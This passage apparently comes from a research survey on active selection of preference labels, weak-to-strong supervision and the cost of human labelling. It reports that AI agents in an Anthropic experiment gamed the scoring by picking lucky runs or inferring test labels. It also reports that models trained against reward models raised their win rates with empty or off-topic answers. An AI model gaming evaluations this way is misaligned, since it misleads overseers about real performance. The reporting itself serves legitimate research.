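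## When random selection does as well

In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, comparing the pairs about which the reward model was most uncertain worked better than comparing random pairs. In RLVR, however, several standard selection rules had only matched random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, published by Giyeong Oh and colleagues in April 2026, found a similar result in training on preferences. Across four models and several judges, active selection of pairs gave no consistent gain over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. Yet other teams found clear gains in experiments that look very similar.

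### What DPO learns from a pair

Oh and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO). Although it needs no separate reward model, DPO has a score of its own. The implied reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the answer's probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely. DPO puts the rewards of the two answers into the Bradley–Terry formula to get $p$, the predicted probability of the choice the judge actually made, and trains the model to minimize $-\ln p$.

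Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other. The gap between their implied rewards is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which gives the first answer a 0.8 chance of being preferred. The strength of the training signal is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the judge's preferred answer. The signal is 0.2 if the judge also prefers the first answer and 0.8 if the judge prefers the second. The model therefore learns a lot from a pair with a large implied gap when it ranks the answers wrongly, and very little when it ranks them correctly.

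### The rule and the test

The selection rule is adapted from a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, and the rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average of $-\ln\pi(y\mid x)$ over those answers. From the answers to those prompts, it then chooses the pairs with the largest implied reward gap. Unlike the vote entropy used for short final answers, this entropy depends on wording, so two correct solutions that are worded differently can raise it.

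The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's collections on harmlessness and helpfulness and from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. The judges used in place of people ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to three versions of GPT-5. The researchers measured the win rate against the model before DPO and the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and common sense. The table gives some of the results, averaged over three runs, with win rates in percentages and accuracy changes in points.

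| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 | 61.5 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
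| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 | 72.0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. With GPT-5 judges, it was ahead in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 points. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B had win rates of 49% to 52% after training on pairs chosen by active learning, so it had hardly improved according to the judges. These results are worse than the "negligible" benefit Oh and colleagues report in their summary.

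With the rule, the model had to score all the candidates, so one round of selecting and training took 181 seconds instead of 9. If people were supplying the labels, the extra three minutes would hardly matter, since a careful comparison of two summaries can take five. But the rule would still have to save some labels to justify the extra time.

### Higher win rates from empty answers

Some models raised their win rates by giving worse answers. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with Beaver, a reward model for safety, the average length of its answers fell from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps. After 500 steps, the win rate was above 70%, but all 16 sampled answers were empty, which made them harmless. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B learned to answer a question about naphthalene with a remark about a rigged election.

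The rule did seem to prevent some of these collapses. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with random pairs and the Beaver judge, and 12.4 points with random pairs and DeBERTa. With selected pairs, it lost almost nothing. The losses with random pairs were uneven across runs. The standard deviation for the Beaver runs was 15.9 points, as would happen if one run lost about 28 points and the other two lost almost none.

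With only three runs per setting, a difference of one collapse could easily be luck. Oh and colleagues describe the protection as smaller for stronger models, but Llama-3.2-3B shows the same pattern on harmlessness with DeBERTa. On general instructions, selection didn't reliably protect the models. With Skywork as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost 9 to 10 points on average under either method, and with DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only with the selected pairs.

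The researchers argue that random selection did as well because a well-trained model's fresh answers are already varied and relevant, so a random pair is informative too. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the answers or the amount of pretraining. They also acknowledge that they tried only one selection rule and did not test models above 7 billion parameters, code, or long-form reasoning.

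### An earlier failure, and a diagnosis

Gleave and Irving (2022) got a similar result with real human choices in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained a 417-million-parameter reward model to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person had preferred. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random from a set of 92,858, ranked them with a selection rule, and revealed the human choice for the top-ranked one, until they had revealed 4,096 choices.

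One rule picked the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. The other two used an ensemble, one for Thompson sampling and the other to pick the comparison with the highest variance. None of the three did significantly better than random selection.

The model's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that summaries it gave a 70% chance won about 70% of the time. But these probabilities combine epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In this dataset the aleatoric part varied greatly between pairs and was often large enough to hide the epistemic part. The ensemble was supposed to separate the two.

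To test whether an ensemble's disagreement tracked its error, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on the whole dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from that model, so they could measure how wrong each prediction was. The correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only 13% of the variation in error, so selecting the pairs with the most disagreement often missed the pairs with the most error.

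They suspect that the ensemble's members were too alike. All had started from the same pretrained language model, with a new final layer and a different sample of the data. Starting from a pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed, but it may produce an ensemble whose members rarely disagree. Training several language models from scratch would test this, but they didn't do so. The task also left little room for any selection rule to improve the results, because a model of this size agreed with people only about 62% of the time even after training on the full dataset.

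### Choosing labels by what they would change

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, ranked pairs by how a label would change the model's weights. The gradient of an answer's implied reward shows how each weight would have to move to raise that reward. If $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the two answers, the rule chooses the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{g^{\top}V^{-1}g},$$

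where the matrix $V$ keeps a record of the directions that earlier pairs have covered.

In a model with only two weights, where $V$ starts as the identity matrix, a pair with $g=(1,0)$ scores 1. After the rule chooses that pair, another with the same $g$ scores only 0.71, while a pair with $g=(0,1)$ still scores 1. The rule therefore favors pairs whose gradients differ in direction from those already chosen. A real model has billions of weights, so the researchers compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

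In each round, the current model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, from which the rule chose 50. A reward model, trained on human choices, labelled the pairs and scored the final answers. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summaries and long answers to questions. They report higher average rewards than with random pairs across models and datasets, but show them only as curves, with no overall figure. In one comparison, the lead had disappeared by the last round.

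They also tested Muldrew and colleagues' method, which *Random Is Hard to Beat* had adapted. It did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Their explanation, which fits the DPO signal described above, is that many large implied gaps are mistakes early in training, and correcting them teaches the model a lot. Later, most of the large gaps are right, so the labels mostly confirm what the model has already learned.

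Another of their tests suggests that no fixed set of pairs is best for every model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different halves of a dataset, then trained each copy on each of three sets of preferences. The set that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest.

### Large gaps and near-ties

ActiveUltraFeedback (Melikidze et al.) reported the largest gains from selection. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for a large predicted difference in quality gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge's scores for the two answers in a pair averaged 4.75 and 1.97 with double reversed Thompson sampling, compared with 4.52 and 3.56 with random selection.

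A cruder method did slightly better still. It always paired an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B and counted the larger model's answer as better, so nobody had to label anything. Its average gain on the four general tests was 13.7 points, one point more than with double reversed Thompson sampling. Much of the benefit with DPO therefore seems to come from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one, which developers can get without estimating uncertainty. The method worked poorly for training a reward model, gaining only 10.0 points, far less than random pairs did.

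The advantage also depends on the training method. With SimPO, a relative of DPO, random pairs gained 16.6 points and double reversed Thompson sampling 18.1, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for the opposite rule for reward models. They consider near-ties the most useful pairs to label, because the reward model's estimates don't yet show which answer is better. Their rule scores a pair by the margin of error of its estimated reward gap minus the size of the gap. If the estimate is 2.0 ± 1.5, the first answer is almost certainly better, and the pair scores −0.5. If it is 0.2 ± 0.6, either answer could be better, and the pair scores 0.4. Their rule therefore chooses the second pair, while a rule based only on the margin of error would choose the first.

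They calculated how many labels this can save in a simple case where labelling one pair reveals nothing about the others. If one of $d$ pairs has a small true gap $\epsilon$, a rule based only on the margin of error needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to rank every pair correctly, while theirs needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Real savings will be smaller, because a language model applies much of what it learns from one pair to others.

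On Anthropic's human comparisons, reward models trained on data chosen by the rule predicted held-out choices better than those trained on data chosen at random or by four other rules, averaged over 50 runs. Zhao and Jun trained only the final scoring layer and kept the underlying language model frozen. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

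### What separates the two sides?

| Study | What the rule looks for | Who wrote the answers | What the labels trained | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | High entropy, then large implied gaps | The model in training | Language model | Similar or worse |
| Gleave and Irving | Uncertainty or ensemble disagreement | Existing summarizers | Reward model | Similar |
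| Lin and colleagues | New directions for the weights | The model in training | Language model | Better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Large predicted gaps | 30 different models | Both, separately | Better, mainly with DPO |
| Zhao and Jun | Undecided rankings | Existing dataset | Reward model | Better |

The first and fourth rows are the most puzzling, because both rules favour large gaps and both studies used DPO. The pool of answers is probably a large part of the reason. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their experiment with answers from only the 15 largest of their 30 models, and the average gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With answers from the five largest and five smallest, the gain was 9.0 points. When all the answers are similarly good, there are few large gaps to select. Answers sampled from a single model are likely to be closer in quality than answers from models of very different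 sizes.

The two papers also estimated the gap differently. At the start of DPO, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every implied reward is zero and the second stage of the rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* has no basis for ranking. Later rankings depend on what the model has learned from the labels so far. *ActiveUltraFeedback* built its ensemble on a model already trained to score answers and updated the ensemble after every batch.

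Keeping a separate reward model can't fully explain why some methods beat random selection. Lin and colleagues improved on random selection without one, while Gleave and Irving trained one throughout and gained nothing. The quality of the uncertainty estimate may matter more. Google's 100 heads had a built-in source of disagreement, and Melikidze and colleagues similarly tied each head to its own random starting point so that the heads would not all converge on one solution. With DPO, however, their most uncertain pairs still did worse than random ones.

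The effect of model strength is harder to judge. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on GPT-2's features to recognize positive sentiment. It was more accurate when trained on 5% of the data chosen by their rule than on a random 40%. Lin and colleagues got inconsistent results with the same rule on newer models, although they ran it without refreshing the answers between rounds. They also observe that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models, which supports the explanation in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. But Google's gain came from a nine-billion-parameter model, larger than any in that study, and Gleave and Irving found no gain with a very small model.

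None of these preference experiments focused on long reasoning, where a random example may well be less informative. Most steps in a solution are easy to judge, so much of the labeling in a random sample goes to easy steps. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* reports a further test of ActPRM, the process reward model trained with labels on uncertain steps. The test compared training on 256,000 solutions that had passed the model's uncertainty filter with training on 256,000 drawn from the whole pool. The filtered set produced a significantly better judge of reasoning steps. The model's training error on that set also stayed higher, which suggests that the filtered solutions were harder.

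## When the supervisor is weaker than the model

A selection rule helps only if somebody can label the examples it selects. People are often least accurate on the examples that are hardest for a strong model, so a rule that selects those examples can also collect the annotators' mistakes.

Suppose annotators mark 1,000 solutions right or wrong. The numbers here are hypothetical and serve only as an illustration:

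| | 1,000 random solutions | 1,000 selected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that contain an error | 200 | 500 |
| Errors the annotators catch | 160 | 275 |
| Errors they miss | 40 | 225 |
| Sound solutions they reject | 60 | 125 |
| Labels that are correct | 90% | 65% |

Selection raises the number of errors caught from 160 to 275 but also raises the number of wrong labels from 100 to 350. The missed errors probably do the most damage, because training reinforces them.

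Adding annotators helps least where the labels are least accurate. If three annotators make independent mistakes and their majority vote decides, the share of errors they catch rises from 80% to 90% in the random batch, but only from 55% to 57% in the selected batch.

### How well people judge hard questions

Real annotators show a similar drop. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked more than 420 people recruited online to answer questions that tested specialist knowledge, fact-checking, reading of long documents and detection of deception. With one set excluded because it was too easy for the AI, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote among the people answered 49.9% correctly. The reported overlap between their correct answers implies that people were right on roughly 60% of the questions the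 model got right, but on only about 29% of those it got wrong.

The researchers then selected the questions on which the model was least confident. People working alone got 28.4% of these right, and the model got 37.7%. The selected set had a larger share of BIG-Bench puzzles, on which people did badly anyway, but that explains only about four percentage points of the fall in human accuracy.

Showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy to 38.3%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The second figure matters more for training because a label that repeats the model's correct answer changes little. Splitting questions into smaller tasks added 25 points on long reading passages but nothing on detecting deception.

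These people answered questions rather than checking a model's reasoning, and specialists would presumably have done better on the specialist questions. But reasoning text can be hard to follow too. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people tried to identify which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced which others. They averaged 29.0%, nobody scored above 50%, and a scientific or technical background made no difference. A person can judge a step correctly without knowing what led the model to it, but not knowing makes it harder to trace an error to its source.

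Help from AI can also make people defer to it. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI analysis, but the analyses from all but one model also did some harm. Some participants said they deferred to the analysis because it seemed expert. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people check GPT-4's answers by searching online, and the people became more confident even in wrong answers.

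In another of their experiments, people read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy where the model was wrong. Reading both arguments first may therefore work better on selected examples than on random ones, because a good selection rule finds more of the model's errors.

Whether a model's explanations help people also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the explanations helped people with logic problems from a law-school admission test, more than experts' explanations did. On visual puzzles, people did no better with the explanations than with the model's answer alone.

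### Weak models in the supervisor's place

Experiments with people are slow, and for the hardest problems nobody may know the right answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, proposed studying the problem with a small model in place of the person:

1. The researchers train a small model on true labels. This weak supervisor then labels new examples, with some mistakes.
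2. They train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with good supervision.

They then calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

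GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which ChatGPT response a person would prefer, which was discouraging for RLHF because it depends on this kind of prediction.

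The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagreed with the supervisor's labels. For the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

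Like majority-vote training, this confidence term can strengthen confident errors. It did not help on every task, and it made small students slightly worse. EleutherAI, a research group, tested several ways to improve on the original results and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from a version of this term.

### The strong model filters its own lessons

In Burns and colleagues' basic experiment, the student learned from every label. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024), the student helped decide which solutions to trust. The student was Llama2-70B, and its supervisors were three much smaller models trained on a separate set of problems with true solutions. The student's own problems came without answers.

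1. The weak model solves each problem. The strong model solves it too, with four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt as examples.
2. If the two final answers match, both solutions go into the student's training data. For grade-school problems, the researchers repeated this step once with the newly trained models.
3. The trained student then solves each problem several times. If one answer is common enough, such as eight out of ten, the method treats it as correct.
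4. Each of these problems yields a preference pair that includes the weak model's solution. It counts as the better solution if its answer matches the common one, and as the worse solution if not. Training on the pairs teaches the student to avoid the weak model's mistakes.

The table shows the results on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, with Gemma-2B as the supervisor. PGR is calculated from the reported accuracies.

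| How Llama2-70B used the weak model's solutions | Accuracy (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B itself | 25.2 | 0 |
| Trained on all of them | 29.0 | 0.08 |
| Four in the prompt, no training | 56.5 | 0.67 |
| Trained on matching answers | 56.0 | 0.66 |
| Then trained on preference pairs | 64.5 | 0.84 |
| Trained on true solutions instead | 72.0 | 1 |

Training on everything the weak model wrote recovered almost none of the gap, and filtering made a very large difference. But putting four of the weak model's solutions in the prompt worked as well as the first stage of training. With four more carefully chosen solutions, the untrained student reached 64.1%, about the same as after both stages. The student could evidently already solve most of these problems and mainly needed to see what a solution should look like.

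The weak model's mistakes provided some new information. With Llama2-7B as the supervisor, preference pairs that included its solutions raised the student's accuracy from 62.6% to 66.2%, while pairs made only from the student's own attempts left it almost unchanged at 62.4%.

The method was less reliable on harder problems. On MATH, the student scored 10.0% after training on all of Gemma-2B's solutions, below Gemma-2B's own 11.6%. Training on the filtered data raised the student's score to 14.2%. Preference training with DPO then lowered it to 11.6%, while a related method, ORPO, raised it to 16.0%. In a test closer to the real problem, Llama3-8B supervised Llama3-70B on OlympicArena, a set of olympiad questions in several sciences. The full method scored 15.7%, compared with 12.5% for training on all of Llama3-8B's solutions, a difference of 10 questions out of 313.

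### Keeping the labels that are probably right

Yang and colleagues' filter keeps problems on which two models agree, whereas active learning usually selects problems on which models disagree. Keeping the agreed problems makes sense when the supervisor is weak, because it can't be relied on to answer the hard ones correctly. The drawback is that two models can also agree on a wrong answer.

To avoid this, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the weak supervisor's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They trained the network on problems with known answers, used it to rank the supervisor's answers to other problems, and trained the student on the highest-ranked ones.

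A 4-billion-parameter student scored 22.0% on AIME competition problems after training on carefully filtered answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor. It scored 19.6% after training on the same number of randomly chosen answers from that supervisor, and 22.9% after training on correct answers. Filtering therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost by using a weak supervisor, although the supervisor solved only about 4% of the test problems.

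In the chess experiments, the network favoured easier puzzles. To test whether that explained the gain, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained students on random puzzles with the same mix of difficulties. The easier mix helped the smaller students but not the two largest, so their gain came from something else, such as more accurate labels.

In a further experiment on chess, each trained student supervised a larger one. A 14-billion-parameter model at the end of this chain solved 48.2% of test puzzles. It solved 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly, and 40.0% when it trained on the dataset's own answers. Some of those answers were not the best moves, which partly explains why weak supervision produced better results.

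The filter still needs problems with known answers, and it worked less well when the new task had a different format. *DC-W2S* (2026) also filters weak supervision, selecting valuable subsets of noisy labels to train process reward models for biology.

### Alice: telling the student where the teacher is unsure

A supervisor can also pass on its doubts. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Alice*, describe a method that gives the student both the weak teacher's answer and a written statement of the teacher's uncertainty:

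1. The teacher writes 100 solutions to a problem.
2. A program groups solutions with similar meanings and takes one from each group. The one from the largest group becomes the teacher's answer.
3. Another model compares these solutions and describes in a few sentences what the teacher seems unsure about.
4. The student solves the problem itself, then sees the teacher's answer and the description. It can keep its own answer, adopt the teacher's or write a new one.
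5. The student trains on its final answers.

Here, the teacher's uncertainty changes how the student uses each label. It doesn't determine which problems get labels, so this is not active learning in the usual sense.

On GSM8K, a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters would have scored 48.2% if trained on true solutions. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 57.7% when trained on the teacher's solutions and 72.3% with Alice. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 79.2% when the teacher first trained the 3-billion-parameter model, which then taught the larger one, compared with 76.8% when the teacher taught it directly. The descriptions of uncertainty seem to have helped considerably, since leaving them out lowered the 79.2% to 72.7%.

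However, a 70-billion-parameter model, far stronger than any of the students, wrote those descriptions. Such a model may be able to point towards the error by comparing several solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a weak teacher could express its own uncertainty.

The 3-billion-parameter student also beat its supposed ceiling, the 61.3% that the same model scored after training on the dataset's true solutions. Its PGR is about 1.8, which suggests that those solutions were poor training material for this model. Wu, Qian and colleagues don't report how well the students did before training, so it is hard to tell how much Alice improved them.

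One of their examples suggests that the student could already solve the problem. A man who could squat 135 pounds adds 265 pounds through training, then gains another 600% from a magic bracer. The teacher added 135 and 265 to get 300 and was uncertain how to apply the 600%. The student applied the percentage correctly and also corrected the sum to 400, although the description of the teacher's uncertainty did not include the sum.

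### A weak critic

Finding something to improve in an answer may be easier than producing the right one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticize a strong model's answers. The weak model didn't have to solve the problems itself, and even a general suggestion, such as checking a boundary case, could be useful. Scalable Interactive Oversight also requires less expertise from its supervisor, because it uses questions that a non-expert can answer.

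The researchers first tested, without any training, whether a weaker model could help a stronger one correct its answers. Of 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B solved 43 (71.7%) on its first attempt and 45 (75.0%) after revising its answers in response to Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% itself.

A strong model might also improve just because it gets a second try. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without criticism, but they tested harmful criticism. On an instruction-following test, the strong model solved 77.8% of tasks at least once in 16 attempts, and 90.8% with criticism and revision. When they reused a criticism that had previously led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one, the score was still 88.0%, so most of that gain may come from revising. On graduate-level science questions, the same harmful criticism removed the whole gain, so the content of the criticism clearly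 mattered there.

To train the strong model, they used a method called on-policy critique distillation:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticizes each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer in response.
3. The method keeps a criticism only if the revised answer is correct and the criticism is relevant and useful.
4. The strong model then trains, without seeing the criticism, to match the word probabilities it has when it does see it.
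5. The updated model writes new answers, and the weak model criticizes those.

The third step, checking that the revised answer is correct, requires an answer key or a judge good enough to replace one, neither of which an outmatched supervisor has. DeepSeek's meta-verification, by contrast, judges whether a criticism describes a real fault.

In the science experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 129 questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. Its average accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Identifying that peak requires the test answers, so the lasting gain was about one percentage point. Instruction-following improved more steadily, from 61.6% to 68.7%. Neither experiment included a model trained with the same answer checks but no criticism, so the gains can't be credited to the weak critic with any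 confidence.

### Passing on a change instead of labels

Several methods from 2026 avoid weak labels by training a small model with reinforcement learning, recording how its word probabilities change, and using that change to guide a larger model. *Allspark* (2026) describes versions that use the change as a reward or add it to the larger model's predictions. This could pass on what the small model learned from its training without making the larger model as weak as the small one.

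*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, using an automatic answer check to decide which of the strong model's attempts to reward. The small model's change only adjusts the size of the updates. The strong model never has to imitate the small one, but the method works only where answers can be checked automatically.

AI agents have also started to search for better methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a half-billion-parameter model supervised a 4-billion-parameter one that was learning to predict which chat responses people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

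The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this to pick lucky runs or work out the test labels. But their best method also improved on the human baselines for mathematics and code, so the gain wasn't entirely an artefact. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it added only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge properly. Still, a PGR near 1 on small models doesn't guarantee a useful gain on a large one.

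### Do weak models stand in well for people?

A high PGR can partly reflect what the student could already do. In one of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' tests of general knowledge, the supervisor scored 52.6%, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4% before any training, and the ceiling was 87.0%. The untrained student's PGR would be 26.8/34.4, or about 0.78. A fair test therefore needs the untrained student's score, preferably measured with a good prompt.

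Drawing out an existing ability can still be valuable. Burns and colleagues argued that the supervisor need not teach new skills if the strong model already understands the task, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically. But the models Burns and colleagues used were trained on much human text, including good solutions to tasks like those tested. They warned that abilities beyond the human level might be harder to draw out, because the training text would contain few examples of them.

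They also warned that human errors might be easier for a model to copy than a small model's errors. In their experiments, large students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than small students did, which helped the large students surpass their supervisors. A model trained on human writing may be much better at predicting a person's mistakes than a small model's, and it would then get a perfect score by imitating the person.

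People and models do make some of the same mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares them on everyday questions about cause and effect, where changing a single word could make both fail. This makes small models more realistic stand-ins for people, but it also limits human supervision, since people can't correct an error they share. The trust network relies on the supervisor's internal activations, so for a human supervisor, developers would need another way to tell when the person is likely to be right.

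None of these weak-to-strong experiments used people as the weak supervisor, though Burns and colleagues suggested having eight-year-olds provide the labels.

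## What a labelling loop costs

Most experiments with selection rules measure cost by the number of labels, because their labels come from a model or an answer key and cost very little. A developer who hires people to label pays for their time, and some labels take far longer than others. The developer also pays to generate and score the candidates, to retrain the model, and sometimes for the time labellers spend waiting.

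### What experts' time costs

For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts marked every step of 200 model-written solutions to recent competition problems. The 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review. That is about two and a half hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step.

Writing out reasoning is slow too. For *VideoMathQA* (2025), a set of mathematics questions about videos, people with at least a master's degree in science took about an hour to write the step-by-step reasoning for one question. They had already spent 30 minutes finding a suitable video and 40 minutes writing the question and answer. The 420 questions took about 115 working days.

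Hourly pay varies as well. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, claimed an average of $86 on its website, according to Fortune (2026). A Financial Times profile summarized by Ben's Bites puts Mercor's average at $95, with up to $375 for radiologists. The highest rate in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) is for a civil rights attorney.

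The work on one *Hard2Verify* solution would cost $125 at $50 an hour, or $215 at $86 an hour. Simpler judgements by lower-paid annotators cost far less. Annotators earned about $7 an hour for *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well systems find the documents needed to answer a question. Each question took 10 minutes to annotate and 4 to validate, which comes to about $1.63 in pay.

Labels can cost more than the computing used to train on them. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that the 600 annotations for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, would have cost about $60,000, assuming $100 each. The computing to train it cost $360. They also estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training leading models. That ratio overstates labelling's share of the whole budget,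 because the computing figure covers only the final training runs and not the experiments before them.

### A break-even calculation

Labels for 10,000 random examples cost $10,000 at $1 each. If labels for selected examples are 2.6 times as useful, as in OpenAI's simulation, a developer could get the same benefit from about 3,850 of them, saving about $6,150 at the same price per label.

But selected examples may take longer to label. If they take twice as long, each label costs $2, the total is $7,700, and the saving falls to about $2,300. The factor of two is an assumption, and the ratio for long proofs could be quite different.

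More generally, if selected labels are $g$ times as useful and take $k$ times as long, the share of the labelling budget saved is

$$1-\frac{k}{g}.$$

The saving disappears when $k$ equals $g$. The table shows the saving on a $10,000 budget:

| Gain from selection | Same time per label | 1.5 times as long | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | $6,150 | $4,230 | $2,310 |
| 2-fold | $5,000 | $2,500 | $0 |
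| 1.5-fold | $3,330 | $0 | −$3,330 |

The middle row is close to the result for ActPRM, which used half as many labels to match the performance of training on the full set. That saving disappears if annotators take twice as long on each selected example. The table also assumes that labels for selected examples are as accurate as labels for random ones, although people make more mistakes on hard examples.

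The developer still has to pay to choose the examples. If each model attempt costs 8 cents, as Cai and colleagues estimated for GPT-3 in 2023, the remaining $2,300 would pay for 28,750 attempts beyond the 10,000 that random labelling needs. Together, these allow about ten attempts for each selected label. By comparison, OpenAI's selector scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Current prices would change this figure, but generating a large pool of candidates can easily use up a small saving.

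Computing costs matter much less when experts provide the labels. If a random label costs $125 and a selected one $250, selection saves about $287,500, and spending a few thousand dollars on extra attempts barely reduces that. Selection therefore makes most sense for expensive labels, provided that experts don't take so long over hard cases that the saving disappears.

A selection rule can also account for cost by dividing a label's expected benefit by its predicted cost, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Suppose one solution offers an expected information gain of 0.18 nats and takes 10 minutes to check, while another offers 0.10 nats and takes 4 minutes. A rule that considers only information gain picks the first, but the cost-aware rule picks the second because it gives 0.025 nats per minute instead of 0.018. The cost-aware rule needs a forecast of annotation time, which some researchers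 make from features such as text length.

### Dividing a budget between people and a model

Cai and colleagues, who had people repair single steps in a model's reasoning, borrowed a model from economics to decide how much human work to buy. The buyer has a budget $m$ and buys $x_1$ units of human work at price $p_1$ and $x_2$ units of model use at price $p_2$. The benefit, or utility, is

$$u=x_1^{c}x_2^{d},$$

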